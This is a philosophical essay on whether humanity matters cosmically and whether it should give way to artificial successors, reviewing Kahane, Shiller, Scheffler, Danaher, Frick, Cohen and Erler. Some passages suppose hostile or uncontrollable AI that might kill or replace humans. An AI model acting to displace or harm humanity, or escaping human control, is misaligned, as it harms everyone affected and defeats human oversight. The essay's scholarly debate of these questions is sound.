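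The experiments with Oloram suggest a better explanation of why people might overrate their own species. People overrate whatever they are thinking about and know most about, even if they have no connection with it. Most people know far more about what humans do than about bacteria or ocean currents, and nearly every history book they have read is about humans. That alone might well lead them to overrate humanity's part in what happens on Earth, even if vanity and memories of their own lives had no effect.

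A researcher could test the original hypothesis by randomly assigning people to write about an event in their own life that they shaped, one in their own life that they only watched, or one in a friend's life. Everyone would then estimate the probability that humans will still be making most of the decisions that shape the world in 2100, rate their own abilities, and say how much a machine with feelings ought to count morally. If autobiographical memory supports confidence in humanity's future by strengthening self-belief, the first group should rate both their own abilities and the probability of continued human control higher than the other two groups do. A few minutes' writing would probably have only a small effect. The researcher would need about 2,100 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups.

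A short writing task cannot undo the effects of a lifetime of remembering, so it would help to study people who remember differently. Psychologists have described healthy adults with "severely deficient autobiographical memory", who know the facts of their own past but cannot relive it. If the hypothesis is right, they should be less likely than others to believe that humanity will always matter. If they are just as confident of this, critics should look elsewhere for the source of the belief.

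### A claim without a rival

The Allies' claims to shares of the credit for winning the Second World War add up to more than 100%, so they cannot all be right, whatever the true history. Each country also has rivals that can contradict it. Humanity has never had a rival that could make its own claim, so if humans credit themselves with nearly everything that matters, the total stays below 100% and nobody objects.

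The lack of a rival makes overclaiming hard to detect, but it is not evidence that humans overclaim. A man who lives alone is right to say he does all the washing-up, and humans are right to say they wrote all the novels of the nineteenth century.

Researchers could still borrow the method of the war study. They could ask one group what percentage of the next century's major events will be due to human decisions, and ask another to divide 100% among human decisions, machines acting on their own, disease, the climate and everything else. If the second group gave humans a much smaller share, the first group's confidence would be partly due to having thought only about humans. Researchers still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth.

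Machines may one day provide the missing competing estimate, since a chatbot can already answer when asked who deserves the credit for a piece of joint work. For now, its answer would be unreliable evidence, because it has learned from human writing and may repeat human estimates, and because the company that sells it has reasons to prefer a generous view of what it can do.

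## Does humanity matter to the universe? 1971 to 2022

People who credit their own country with 40% of world history often go to the other extreme when they compare the Earth with the rest of the universe, and conclude that nothing humans do matters. The Earth is tiny, and humans arrived late. If the universe's 13.8 billion years were squeezed into a single year, *Homo sapiens* would appear about eleven minutes before midnight on 31 December.

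### Why size proves nothing

In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the usual reasons for thinking life is absurd fail to show that it is. One such reason is that nothing people do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's deeds will not matter then. He added that if a person's happiness today does not matter today, it would hardly help if it mattered in a million years. Another reason is that life is too short, but Nagel answered that a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. Similarly, if human lives are absurd at people's present size, they would be no less absurd if people were large enough to fill the universe.

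Nagel thought life is absurd because people take their lives very seriously, yet can always step back and see that everything they are serious about is open to doubt. This reason is unrelated to size. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse cannot step back. Nagel argued that if nothing matters, then that does not matter either, so he recommended irony.

An absurd life might still be important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* notes that some philosophers distinguish the meaning of a life from its importance relative to the value of other beings in the universe. A nurse may find her work deeply meaningful even if no historian ever mentions her. Nagel's arguments show that smallness does not make life absurd, but they leave open whether humanity is important.

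### Kahane's argument

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), Kahane argues that humanity may be immensely important. He agrees that size has no effect on final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. A toothache is as bad in a giant as in a dwarf, and as bad in an infinite universe as in a small one.

A thing's significance, unlike its value, depends on what else is there, and it determines how much attention the thing deserves. If a man with a stain on his suit witnesses a fatal accident, the stain is as bad as before, but he ought to stop thinking about it. Things usually become less significant as the context widens, so people expect them to have no significance in the context of the whole universe.

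Kahane thinks they forget how empty the universe is. A wider context makes something less significant only if that context contains other things of value. If one person is in agony among thousands of others in agony, her pain is a small part of the total suffering. If she is alone, her pain is all of it, whether she is in a cupboard or a vast hall.

In a later paper, Kahane sets out the argument formally. Slightly simplified, it runs:

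1. A thing's cosmic significance depends on how much difference it makes to the total final value of the universe, compared with other things.
2. If only one thing in the universe has final value, that thing makes all the difference.
3. Life on Earth has final value.
4. So if nothing beyond the Earth has final value, life on Earth is as cosmically significant as anything can be.

A pessimist can accept all four steps, because the value of life on Earth might be negative. If humans turned the Earth into a hell and there was nobody else in the universe, they would have made the universe itself bad. Kahane sees little in the argument to flatter humans, since being alone would be a lucky accident and being better than cosmic dust isn't very impressive.

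David Benatar, a South African philosopher who thinks that human life is mostly bad, objects that having the *most* value is different from having *much* value. The bowhead whale may live for two centuries, but even if no creature anywhere lived longer, its life would be short by the standards of the universe. Kahane replies that the analogy works against Benatar. A whale's size is negligible compared with the size of the universe, but if there is no life elsewhere, Earth contains all the value in the universe. This is a good reply, but it makes significance easy to achieve, since even a single slug would have it if nothing else in the universe were alive.

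### Is the question confused?

Bernard Williams dismissed the question, arguing that there is no cosmic point of view. Kahane thinks Williams confused the source of value with the range of things being considered. For Kahane, the cosmic standpoint takes in everything and need not belong to anyone.

Someone who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can still take up this standpoint. She can say that a prehistoric animal's agony was bad even though it died long before humans existed, just as someone who believes that humans invented mathematics can still calculate the age of the universe. The size of the universe also has no bearing on whether value is objective, because if a purely physical universe has no room for objective value, shrinking it to the size of a matchbox would not change that.

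This shows that Kahane's question is not confused, but a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters at all, can still reject step 3. Kahane replies that hardly anyone sincerely believes that the slow death of innocent people makes no difference to value, and that it is idle to doubt that it makes a difference. He cannot prove that it does, but few arguments in ethics establish more than this.

### Toads and canyons

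Step 3 is about life on Earth, which includes other animals that can suffer. To reach a conclusion about humans in particular, Kahane adds the premise that humans have far more value than other animals. He notes that some people defend this premise by pointing to reason or morality and others by pointing to a greater capacity for well-being, and that only a small minority denies it.

Wide agreement is weak support here, because critics of human exceptionalism say the agreement comes from bias. Korsgaard, for instance, finds no standpoint from which humans could be more important than animals. So Kahane's argument cannot defend exceptionalism against these critics. It shows at most that if humans have a special value on Earth, and the Earth is alone, they also have a special significance in the universe. *Is It Hubris to Think We Matter* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, grants that humans may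 overrate themselves in relation to animals, but argues that it is hard to see how the planet and all the life on it could matter less than people thought.

If humans had impressive cosmic significance, toads would too, which Benatar considers absurd. Kahane accepts the implication. He invites readers to imagine holding a toad and thinking that nothing remotely like it exists beyond the Earth. In his view, people find toads unremarkable only because they live on a planet full of animals.

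Lifeless things pose a greater threat to humanity's significance. Some philosophers believe that a beautiful canyon has value even if nobody ever sees it. If so, the trillions of beautiful canyons that may exist on other planets could together have more value than everything on Earth. Kahane finds it absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all those canyons. Few people would think an asteroid had improved the world if it killed every living thing but left magnificent craters.

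### Shares of value

In *Are we cosmically insignificant?* (2013), the philosopher John Danaher turns Kahane's idea into a fraction, dividing the value of a thing by all the value in the universe. In a universe with one tortured child and nothing else of moral concern, the child's torture has a significance of 1. If there are ten thousand such children, each one's torture has a significance of 1/10,000, although none of them suffers any less.

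Suppose that all human lives, past and future, have a total value of 100 units. The numbers below are invented.

| What the universe contains | Humanity's value | All value | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Humans, and other animals worth 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| A thousand equal civilisations, one of them human | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Humans, and successors who create a million times as much value | 100 | 100,000,100 | 0.0001% |

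Kahane discusses solitude, other animals and other civilisations, but not technological successors, so applying his reasoning to them is an extension. He comes closest when he says that humans would matter even less if many other civilisations had far surpassed their greatest achievements. He also points out that a God of infinite value would leave humans with a negligible share of the total value. Kahane thinks God's existence would therefore make humans insignificant, the reverse of what believers often fear.

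Humanity's own value is 100 in every row. Its share of the total falls to about a millionth when the successors arrive, but only because they add so much value. Friendships are still as happy and bereavements as painful as before, so the fall in humanity's share is not evidence about the worth of human lives.

In 2013 Kahane thought that rarity could add some value, as it does for a one-of-a-kind antique statue. If so, humans would lose this extra value when they stopped being rare. His later argument does not depend on this claim, and in it he agrees with Benatar that the existence of other valuable things does not change a thing's own value.

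Humanity's share of the total value stops making sense as a measure when some of the value is negative. If human lives are worth 100 and the suffering of farm animals is worth −90, the total is 10 and humanity's share is 1,000%. If the suffering is worth −100, the total is zero and there is no share to calculate. One remedy is to ignore the minus signs, which in the first example would give humans 100 out of 190, or about 53%. Kahane considers a similar remedy in *Importance, Fame, And Death*, but he is not sure that it works. His example is Napoleon, who was clearly important even if the good and the harm he did largely cancel out.

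### Hughes on causal power

In *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, Hughes (2017) argues that Kahane misunderstands what troubles people. Hughes quotes writers from Blaise Pascal to John Updike who describe feeling crushed by the universe. In these passages they dwell on how small and brief human life is, and none of them mentions the possibility of other civilisations. Hughes adds that his own sense of insignificance does not go away when he imagines a lifeless universe, and if anything gets worse.

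Hughes thinks that people are troubled by their lack of causal power. Things can be significant without having value. When a storm meets warm, moist air and becomes a hurricane, meteorologists call the air significant, even if the hurricane strikes land where nothing lives. In the same sense, humans are insignificant because they affect almost nothing in the universe. Hughes suspects that they would feel pleased with themselves if they could control stars and galaxies. His theory might also explain why people seldom felt insignificant when they believed in a small universe with the Earth at its centre.

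Kahane points out that people who used galaxies for their own purposes would gain things they value, such as new worlds to live on. His orbit turner, which moves only lifeless planets, is a better test of whether people want power for its own sake. He doubts that they do, since even tyrants want to control other people and have little interest in moving lifeless objects.

Kahane's test seems fair, but it does not explain Hughes's observation. If value determines significance, the thought of being alone in the universe should make people feel more significant, and Hughes says that it does not. Kahane could explain this, since he thinks that people confuse considering the whole universe with looking at the Earth from a great distance. Anyone's pain is easy to ignore from far enough away. So picturing the Earth from a distance may make people feel insignificant whether or not they are, and a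 critic who debunks their sense of importance should be equally suspicious of this feeling.

The two philosophers disagree less about what is worth wanting. Hughes agrees that power is valuable only as a means, and he calls despair at lacking it a form of narcissism, because most of what matters to people is on Earth.

Benatar seems to hold a compromise view that requires both power and value. He argues that nothing humans do has any effect beyond the Earth, so they have no significant impact on the broader universe. Kahane replies that this confuses the *rest* of the universe with the universe *as a whole*. A part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. For example, weeks of terrible suffering at the end of a pleasant life make that life much worse, although they have no effect on the earlier years.

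Kahane's literary example is less convincing. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts, and Kahane believes Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure if Brod had obeyed. Many people would say Kafka's novels would have been just as good but not important, because nobody would have read them.

### A species known for its successors

Neither Hughes nor Kahane applies his view to a species whose main effect was to create its successors. Humans would be such a species if they built intelligent machines and then died out, and the machines spread across the galaxy for a billion years.

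On Hughes's view, humanity would have enormous causal significance, like the warm air that turns a storm into a hurricane. This would be true whether or not the machines had minds or did anything worthwhile. But humans would have this significance only as a starting point, because nothing further would depend on their decisions once the machines had taken over.

Kahane's answer depends on whether the machines' existence has value. If they feel nothing and nothing matters to them, even rearranging every planet in the galaxy would be as pointless as shifting orbits for fun. If their existence is valuable, humanity gets some credit, because Kahane counts the value a thing brings about as well as the value it has.

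It is hard to say how much credit humanity deserves for the value its successors create. One of Kahane's measures of importance is how much value would have been lost if a thing had never existed. In the example with successors, there would have been no machines without humans, so all 100,000,100 units of value depend on humanity and its importance is 100%. If only the machines had never existed, 99.9999% of the value would have been lost, so the two figures add up to almost 200%. This total is not a mistake, because most of the value needed both humans and machines. The first living cell also gets 100% on this measure, so we learn little about humans in particular from the figure. Kahane leaves open how to divide the credit when several causes contribute.

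Some futurists find this role inspiring. In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, Dorobantu (2021) criticises what he calls the "midwife proposal", the view that inventing AI fulfils humanity's cosmic destiny. He attributes it to Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock. But humans could bring about something tremendous without that being their purpose, and Kahane regards their existence as a kind of accident. Being important for one's effects can also be little comfort. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was a turning point in history because of the war that followed, but he did not benefit from that importance.

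Kahane comes close to the question of replacement when he writes that it is good from the point of view of the universe if beings like us exist, but "not especially important" that they should be humans. Others as good or much better might have evolved instead. He adds that now that humans exist, they are not at all easy to replace if life is rare. But if engineers could build beings whose lives were at least as valuable, humans would become replaceable by Kahane's standard, even in an otherwise empty universe. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit seems to have been untroubled by this. He wrote that if there are no rational beings elsewhere, whether the existence of the universe will have been worth it may depend on "us and our successors".

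### Is anybody out there?

Astronomers have found no sign of life beyond the Earth, and they disagree about what this means. *The Ethics of Astrobiology and the Cosmic Bet Argument* (Lo Sapio, 2024) reviews the evidence. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, since a universe full of civilisations ought to show some trace of them. According to the Rare Earth hypothesis, there is no trace because intelligent life needs a very unlikely combination of conditions. However, the astrophysicist Richard Gott argued in 1993 that most places with intelligent observers are by definition not special, so the Earth is probably not special either. But Gott's principle is about where observers find themselves, and we would find ourselves on the Earth even if it were the only planet with observers.

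Failing to find life elsewhere would not prove that humans are alone. In *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008), the physicist Don Page considers a universe, or a collection of universes, so vast that it would contain enormous numbers of other humans even if life were extremely rare. Humanity's share of all value would then be close to zero. Page still thinks each person is important just for being human, as each person on Earth is even though nearly a hundred billion people have lived there. His view is compatible with Kahane's, which is about humanity's share of all value rather than the worth of each person.

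A commenter on Kahane's 2016 blog post *Anybody Out There?* asked whether beings that far away, who could never affect anyone on Earth, could still affect our importance. Kahane's theory implies that they could, because it counts all the value there is. Someone who finds that odd could count only the part of the universe that humans could in principle reach, but would then be describing a large region rather than the universe.

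Comparing shares of value also requires a common scale. If value is objective, there may be one, though nobody has said how to measure value on it. If value depends on the valuers' attitudes, those of humans and machines might differ so much that each group would calculate that it had created nearly all the value. Kahane rightly says that value can depend on attitudes without being relative to each group, but he does not show that beings with very different minds would agree.

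### Does a large share give a right to survive?

Since nobody knows whether humans are alone in the universe, Lo Sapio proposes a "cosmic bet" on their survival. Their extinction would be bad for them and might also be a disaster for the universe. Their survival would be good for them and at worst neutral for the universe. *Ethics of existential risk* lists cosmic significance among the five moral foundations that Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, discusses for preventing such catastrophes. According to Lo Sapio, Ord reasons that if humans are the only beings who can choose between right and wrong, they alone are responsible for the history of the universe.

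Lo Sapio offers the bet as an answer to Benatar, who believes that human life contains more harm than good. But the bet assumes that human survival is at worst neutral, and if Benatar is right and humans are alone, their survival makes the whole universe worse. The bet also supports the survival of intelligence and morality, which need not be human. Machines that could tell right from wrong would share the responsibility that Ord describes, and might fulfill it better than humans could.

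Kahane says that if intelligent life is common, human extinction would be a sad footnote on the cosmic scale. Losing an early copy of *Hamlet* would matter less if several other playwrights had been as good as Shakespeare, although the play would be just as wonderful. This is plausible for a manuscript, but people, unlike manuscripts, have an interest in their own survival. If astronomers discovered 999 equal civilisations tomorrow, humanity's share of all value would drop from 100% to 0.1%, but it would be no more acceptable to kill everyone on Earth.

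In Kahane's account, Confucius and Queen Victoria were far more important than most people, but everyone has the same moral status. A woman alive today is roughly one eight-billionth of living humanity, and nobody may kill her to make room for someone more important. Similarly, successors with a million times humanity's value would not gain a right to remove humans merely because they had the larger share of value. They would need some further argument, such as a duty to create better lives.

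## Should humanity be replaced? Arguments from 2002 to 2026

Most people think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. Anyone who believes in a duty to make way for better lives must show either that this view is wrong or that the new lives would make up for the loss. The replacement thesis, which holds that humanity should give way to artificial beings who would live better lives, relies mainly on the second argument. Some philosophers had already argued that the end of humanity would not be a terrible loss.

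### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the Sun will not last forever. The philosopher James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when this happens. He thinks people have good reasons to want successors, but these reasons are personal. People want somebody to think about them and their work after they die, much as parents want to leave behind something they value. Lenman considers this desire virtuous, but warns that it can become pathological, as when a couple have children no matter how much harm they expect the children to suffer.

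Everyone dies eventually, but it still matters whether a woman dies at thirty or at eighty, because dying at thirty deprives her of fifty years she might have enjoyed. This reasoning doesn't extend to humanity ending early because people stop having children, since people who are never born don't exist to lose anything.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On what Torres calls an "equivalence view", only going extinct can be bad. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would kill the most people, but nothing would be bad about humanity fading away if everyone freely chose not to have children. Torres accepts this view with some qualifications. Stoner, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, says that someone can prefer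 humanity to end sooner without being incoherent or hating people.

Others think that being extinct would be a further loss. Parfit held that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also rule out everything good in the future. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. But if extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents happy lives, it may not be terrible when machines go on to live even more of them.

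### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humans should engineer their own extinction for the sake of better artificial lives. He makes two assumptions about artificial minds.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. These minds could fall in love, appreciate a mathematical theorem and write novels full of self-doubt. The most controversial part is that they could be conscious, and he only sketches an argument for this. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine made of such parts could behave just as humans do, and people already infer from animals' behaviour and brains that they have experiences.

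Shiller also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave human failings out of the machines. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people grow old and ill, want things they cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. Designers would not need to copy any of this. But Shiller mentions futurists who fear that machines cleverer than humans would be hard to predict and control. He calls this fear somewhat selfish, but if the futurists are right, designers may not get the kind and contented machines his argument depends on.

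His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so while sacrificing comparatively little themselves, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids people to benefit themselves by imposing far greater burdens on future generations, even if those generations would not have existed otherwise. The last clause deals with a well-known puzzle. Suppose a government burns all the coal it can find, and a century later the climate is miserable. The policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people alive then would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed any of them. Most people nevertheless think the policy was wrong, and the principle captures that judgement.

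Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm should also accept the duty to benefit. When a choice determines who will exist, no particular person ends up better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. So the duty not to harm can only be a duty not to choose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that seems to be a duty to choose the better future. He adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, people could adopt almost none of them.

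Shiller argues that because resources are limited, the land and energy that keep humans alive could instead support artificial beings with better lives. He concludes that once people can design such beings, and the beings use resources more efficiently than humans do, humans should let their own species die out and leave the resources to them. He compares this to Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. But he thinks the reasons for replacement are stronger, because the benefits would continue through every later generation.

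Shiller claims that replacing ourselves with artificial descendants would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species. He does not want anyone to use force, commit suicide, or be prevented from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong.

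### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make human lives better, since a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He grants that some obstacles help, but thinks humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right number. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy becoming solvent later. If some weaknesses are good for a life, designers could include them, and Shiller says they could even build creatures with gambling problems. A creature might reasonably resent a designer who gave it a gambling problem to make its life more meaningful.

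Another objection is that people could use medicine and genetics to improve themselves. Shiller expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. This reply depends on predictions about two technologies, and it would weaken if medicine advanced faster than he expects.

The last objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, which is a reason to preserve them along with gorillas and pandas. Shiller answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have been disastrous for nature's variety. He doubts it would be fair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. But if the species does have value, he says, a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

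This concession means that Shiller's argument supports a much smaller human population more clearly than it supports extinction. Suppose that a planet could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 60 each or 20 billion machines with a well-being of 90 each. Total well-being would be 600 billion with only humans and 1,800 billion with only machines. If 1% of the resources went to humans, there would be 100 million humans and 19.8 billion machines, with a total of 1,788 billion. Keeping the humans would reduce total well-being by less than 1%, so even a small reason to preserve humanity could justify it. This also doesn't seem unfair to those humans, who would have good lives and would not otherwise exist.

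### The charge of bias

Shiller notes that sceptics can read his argument as a *reductio*, in which an absurd conclusion shows that some premise must be false. They could deny that anyone can make artificial minds or know that they have succeeded. Shiller finds this reasonable, but points out that anyone who relies on it would have no moral objection left if scientists came to understand consciousness better. Sceptics could also say that humans have some value that is hard to replace, or that people owe very little to future generations, though he calls this last view extreme.

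But perhaps people owe future generations only decent lives, rather than the best possible ones. This would explain why it is wrong to ruin the climate, which could push later lives below a decent level. It would not require anyone to give up having ordinary children so that blissful machines could exist instead. A sceptic who accepts this view can keep a version of the duty not to harm and reject the duty that Shiller derives from it.

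Finally, Shiller warns that humans are not neutral judges because they are understandably attached to their own existence. Such attachments lead people to favour their own sex, race or species. He says fair readers should do their best to set these biases aside.

As with the charge of speciesism, Shiller would have to show that attachment to humanity resembles racism more than it resembles love for one's family. This is harder because he wants the ideal successors to be "deeply caring" and "loyal". He would have to explain why loyalty is a virtue in a machine but a defect when humans feel it towards one another. Even a biased person can have a good argument, and three philosophers have given reasons to keep humanity going that do not obviously depend on favouring one's own kind.

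### Projects that need someone later

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that thirty days after their death an asteroid will destroy all human life. Although their own lives would be no shorter, Scheffler expects most people to feel grief and despair, and to lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist may see little point in looking for a cancer cure that nobody will be alive to use. Scheffler concludes that the value people find in their own lives depends heavily on other people living after them. He calls this continuation of human life the "collective afterlife".

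Scheffler's other story, about universal infertility, is closer to Shiller's proposal. Nobody dies early, but no more children are born. If he is right about how people would react, even a gentle extinction might deprive the last generations of much of the meaning in their lives. Replacement would then do humans serious harm, and Shiller's principle applies only when the harm to them is comparatively small.

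Scheffler relies on readers reacting to these stories in a certain way, and not everyone will. Somebody absorbed in playing the cello or looking after a sick friend might carry on much as before. People also know that humanity will end eventually, and this rarely stops them from working. Lenman can explain both facts, since he thinks people want successors of their own but have no impersonal reason to want the series of generations to be as long as possible.

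The charge of bias has little force against Scheffler. The cancer researcher needs patients because she needs someone who can benefit from her work, and she would need them even if she thought humans were no better than other creatures.

Machines might satisfy this need for some projects but not for others. A composer could be glad that machines would go on performing and enjoying her music, but the cancer researcher could not take the same comfort, since machines do not get cancer. This is a problem for Shiller because the more his successors differ from humans by having better lives, the fewer human projects they will have reason to continue.

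### Danaher on artificial offspring

Danaher thinks that the right machines could provide Scheffler's collective afterlife. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher begins with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data builds himself a daughter called Lal. Viewers sympathise with Data for trying to be like humans, but Danaher thinks that humans should hope to become more like Data. His argument has five steps:

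1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives their lives meaning.
3. So they have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife of the right sort.
5. So people have reason to try to create artificial offspring.

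Scheffler writes about human beings living on, but Danaher requires only that "human-like" beings do. They would not need a childhood or a special bond with a parent, but they would have to perceive the world much as humans do and care about similar things, and they should be less vulnerable to disease and infirmity. Danaher thinks characteristics like these, rather than genes, matter for meaning.

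Danaher says the argument is about what artificial offspring would do for people alive now. It gives people a reason to create them, but other moral duties could outweigh that reason. The argument requires only reasonable confidence that the offspring will exist, though he assumes that how reasonable this confidence is depends partly on how likely they are to exist. Scheffler observes that nobody would be reassured by the offer of a pill that made them falsely believe there would be future generations, and an empty promise of robots would presumably be no better.

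The argument supports adding artificial offspring more strongly than it supports replacing biological ones. If humans have an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years and artificial offspring have an independent 90% chance, the probability that at least one group survives is 98%, so anyone who wants a collective afterlife should want both. But the chances may not be independent. If the machines might kill humans, creating them makes human survival less likely, and machines that destroyed humanity might have little interest in carrying on its projects.

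Danaher's offspring would also have to be robust while remaining human-like. Much of human art and friendship is about illness, ageing and the fear of losing people. Machines that never faced these things might understand a poem about a dying father as well as a historian understands medieval warfare, but not care about it as the poet hoped.

### Keeping what already exists

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) asks why people should ensure that humanity survives. One answer is that they should maximise the number of happy lives. Frick favours another, that humanity has final value and the right response to that value is to sustain it. He points to human capacities such as language, moral thought and art. On this view, people can want humanity to continue without thinking that a world of twenty billion people is better than a world of ten billion.

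In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton gives another reason not to rely on happiness alone. A dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness than a utopia, but losing a utopian future seems much worse than losing a dystopian one.

Frick's view is not obviously biased either. A visiting Martian who recognised the final value of humanity would have the same reason as humans to preserve it, just as people have reason to preserve tigers. Humans may overrate their species, as they may overrate their country, but to show that Frick does so, a critic would have to argue that language and art lack the value he sees in them.

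Successors are a harder case for Frick's premise, which does not by itself explain why anyone should keep humanity when something of equal or greater value could replace it. If humanity has final value because of its capacities, machines with the same capacities would have final value too, and machines with better versions of them might have more. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that views like Frick's inevitably face conflicts between the extra value they appeal to and the welfare of future lives, and cannot plausibly resolve them. Shiller's proposal creates such a conflict, between the value of humanity and the happiness of machines.

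The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested a way to fill this gap. He held that people have reason to keep existing valuable things, even if they could replace them with slightly better ones. A curator should not destroy a fine painting to reuse the canvas for a finer one. If she cared only about the amount of beauty, she would make the exchange, but then she would not value the painting itself. Cohen also described a more personal attachment to particular things, such as his own worn eraser, which he would have hated to lose even for an identical replacement. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites both Frick and Cohen for the view that humanity deserves this conservative attitude.

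Cohen's conservatism gives people a good answer to the charge of bias because it does not favour any group. If machines had lived on Earth for ten thousand years and were considering replacing themselves with humans, it would count in favour of keeping the machines. It would also give those machines a reason to keep any remaining humans. Cohen can admit that a replacement would be better and still see a reason to refuse it. A critic may call this a bias towards the status quo, but people with that bias wrongly think that existing things are better.

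That reason is not absolute. Cohen did not think people should keep injustices just because they exist, and a large enough improvement could outweigh the loss of something valuable. Since Shiller imagines lives much better than human ones, Cohen's attitude alone may not defeat his argument. Still, on Cohen's view, supporters of replacement must count the end of humanity as a real loss, and they cannot cancel that loss just by pointing to the quality of the new lives.

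It is also unclear what a conservative would have to keep. Every human now alive will die within about 120 years, so what he preserves must be able to survive a complete change of members, as a college does. A college also remains the same college when it first admits women. If machines joined human families and universities one by one over several centuries, a conservative might regard them as new members of an old institution. He could not say this of machines that a company built elsewhere and then put in humanity's place. Shiller's token communities would not satisfy him either, because a few villages could keep the species alive without keeping its physics or its orchestras.

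### Successors as insurance

Moravec and Minsky welcomed artificial successors, but Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, recommend them only as a fallback. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent extinction. But if an incurable virus or runaway climate change were going to kill everyone, they would want humans to leave behind successors who could preserve some of that value. The danger would have to develop slowly, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors that were not already prepared.

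Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother fears that her sick daughter will die and asks a robot to learn to impersonate her. Robots could similarly study particular people, learn their habits, opinions and tastes, and receive their memories as stories, pictures and sounds. In a later reply to a critic, Lavazza and Vilaça stress that they mean instructing an AI to have human-like dispositions, not uploading the contents of a mind.

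There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide whether to leave out criminals, for example, or to copy only the young. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave such choices to an algorithm, which they expect to be less biased than other methods. But the algorithm would need a standard for ranking candidates, and people would disagree about that standard at least as much as about the candidates.

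In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) worries that this plan accepts extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. The plan is especially weak against a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to stop one. Erler answers that friendly machines powerful enough to do this could presumably save the humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the hostile AI might itself count as a successor, since humans would have made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler sees little reason to expect the qualities they want in a successor from a system built only as a tool.

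Erler does not reject the idea of insurance, because prevention may fail. A person who installs smoke alarms can still sensibly insure her house. But a buyer should know what insurance covers, so he asks how much value there would be in the world the successors inherited.

### Successors who feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça admit that their robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, but claim that a world of such robots would still keep part of its value. The robots might behave very morally, as Klara does when she gives up one of her own components to help the girl. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like humans existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça think this gives the robots an "intermediate" value, more than a tool's but less than that of a creature that can feel.

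Erler explores whether people could survive as unconscious machines. Some philosophers think that a person survives if enough of her memories, beliefs and intentions continue. If a machine could have these without experiencing anything, she might survive as that machine. And if some things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for people whether or not they feel anything, her new existence might even be good for her.

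Erler doubts these assumptions and asks how many people would want extra years in the condition of a sleepwalker. They might learn everything in the encyclopedia or finish an ambitious novel, but they would be unaware of doing it, and no conscious being would ever read the book. He thinks few would accept. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. These systems keep surpassing past achievements in science and other fields, but nobody is conscious of any of it, and he sees little value in such a world.

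This seems right about the robots' moral behaviour. Klara's sacrifice would be admirable if she could suffer or had something to lose, but if neither she nor anyone else felt anything, it is hard to see who would benefit. The prospect of restarting life is a better reason to build unconscious successors. They would be valuable in the way a seed bank is, because of what may grow from it. If they never produced a conscious being, they would not have that value.

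Erler suggests reading Lavazza and Vilaça's argument as a case for building *conscious* successors. This would make the insurance worth much more, but it would require a reliable test of consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss one that involves asking a machine how it thinks about reincarnation or leaving its body. They admit that advanced language models could easily pass it if their training did not prevent this, and machines that passed might still feel nothing.

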